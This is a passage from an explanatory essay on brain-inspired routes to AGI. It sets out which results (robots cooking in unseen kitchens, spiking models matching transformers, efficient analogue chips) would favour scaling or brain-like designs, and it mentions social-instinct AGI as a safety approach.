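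Another reply is that engineers could choose to copy the parts of the brain that make people care about one another. A 2022 LessWrong post by Byrnes describes "social-instinct AGI" as one of two paths to safety. This would require a good understanding of how those instincts work, and Bostrom's concern remains if researchers work out how the brain learns first. Byrnes evidently shares that concern, since according to Shapira, Byrnes puts the chance of catastrophe at 90%.

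### Observations that would favour each position

Success at the tasks critics have chosen would most strengthen the case for scaling. For example, a robot controlled by a conventional network might cook in kitchens it had never seen, or a deployed model might learn a new job over several months without losing older skills. Either result would remove one of the main reasons for thinking that conventional networks lack something essential.

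The critics' case would be stronger if these abilities barely improved while training compute grew a hundredfold, then improved sharply once researchers added a feature from the brain. To attribute the improvement to spikes, researchers would have to show that the same network does clearly worse without them. A spiking language model trained from scratch that matched a transformer at equal compute would also be strong evidence, because existing ones need many times more compute.

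The 20-watt argument would support spiking hardware more directly if a chip ran a highly capable model on tens of watts and lost most of its energy savings when engineers replaced its spikes with low-precision numbers. The case for mortal computation depends mainly on whether analogue chips can learn a task as hard as ImageNet by themselves, using much less energy than a GPU. An efficient way to copy what one chip had learned would remove Hinton's main objection.

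Byrnes predicts that language models will level off and that a different kind of learning will overtake them with much less computation. If a small laboratory matched a leading model with a thousandth of its training compute, that would be strong evidence for a better algorithm. If efficiency instead keeps improving in small steps at the largest companies, a sudden breakthrough by an outsider will look less likely.
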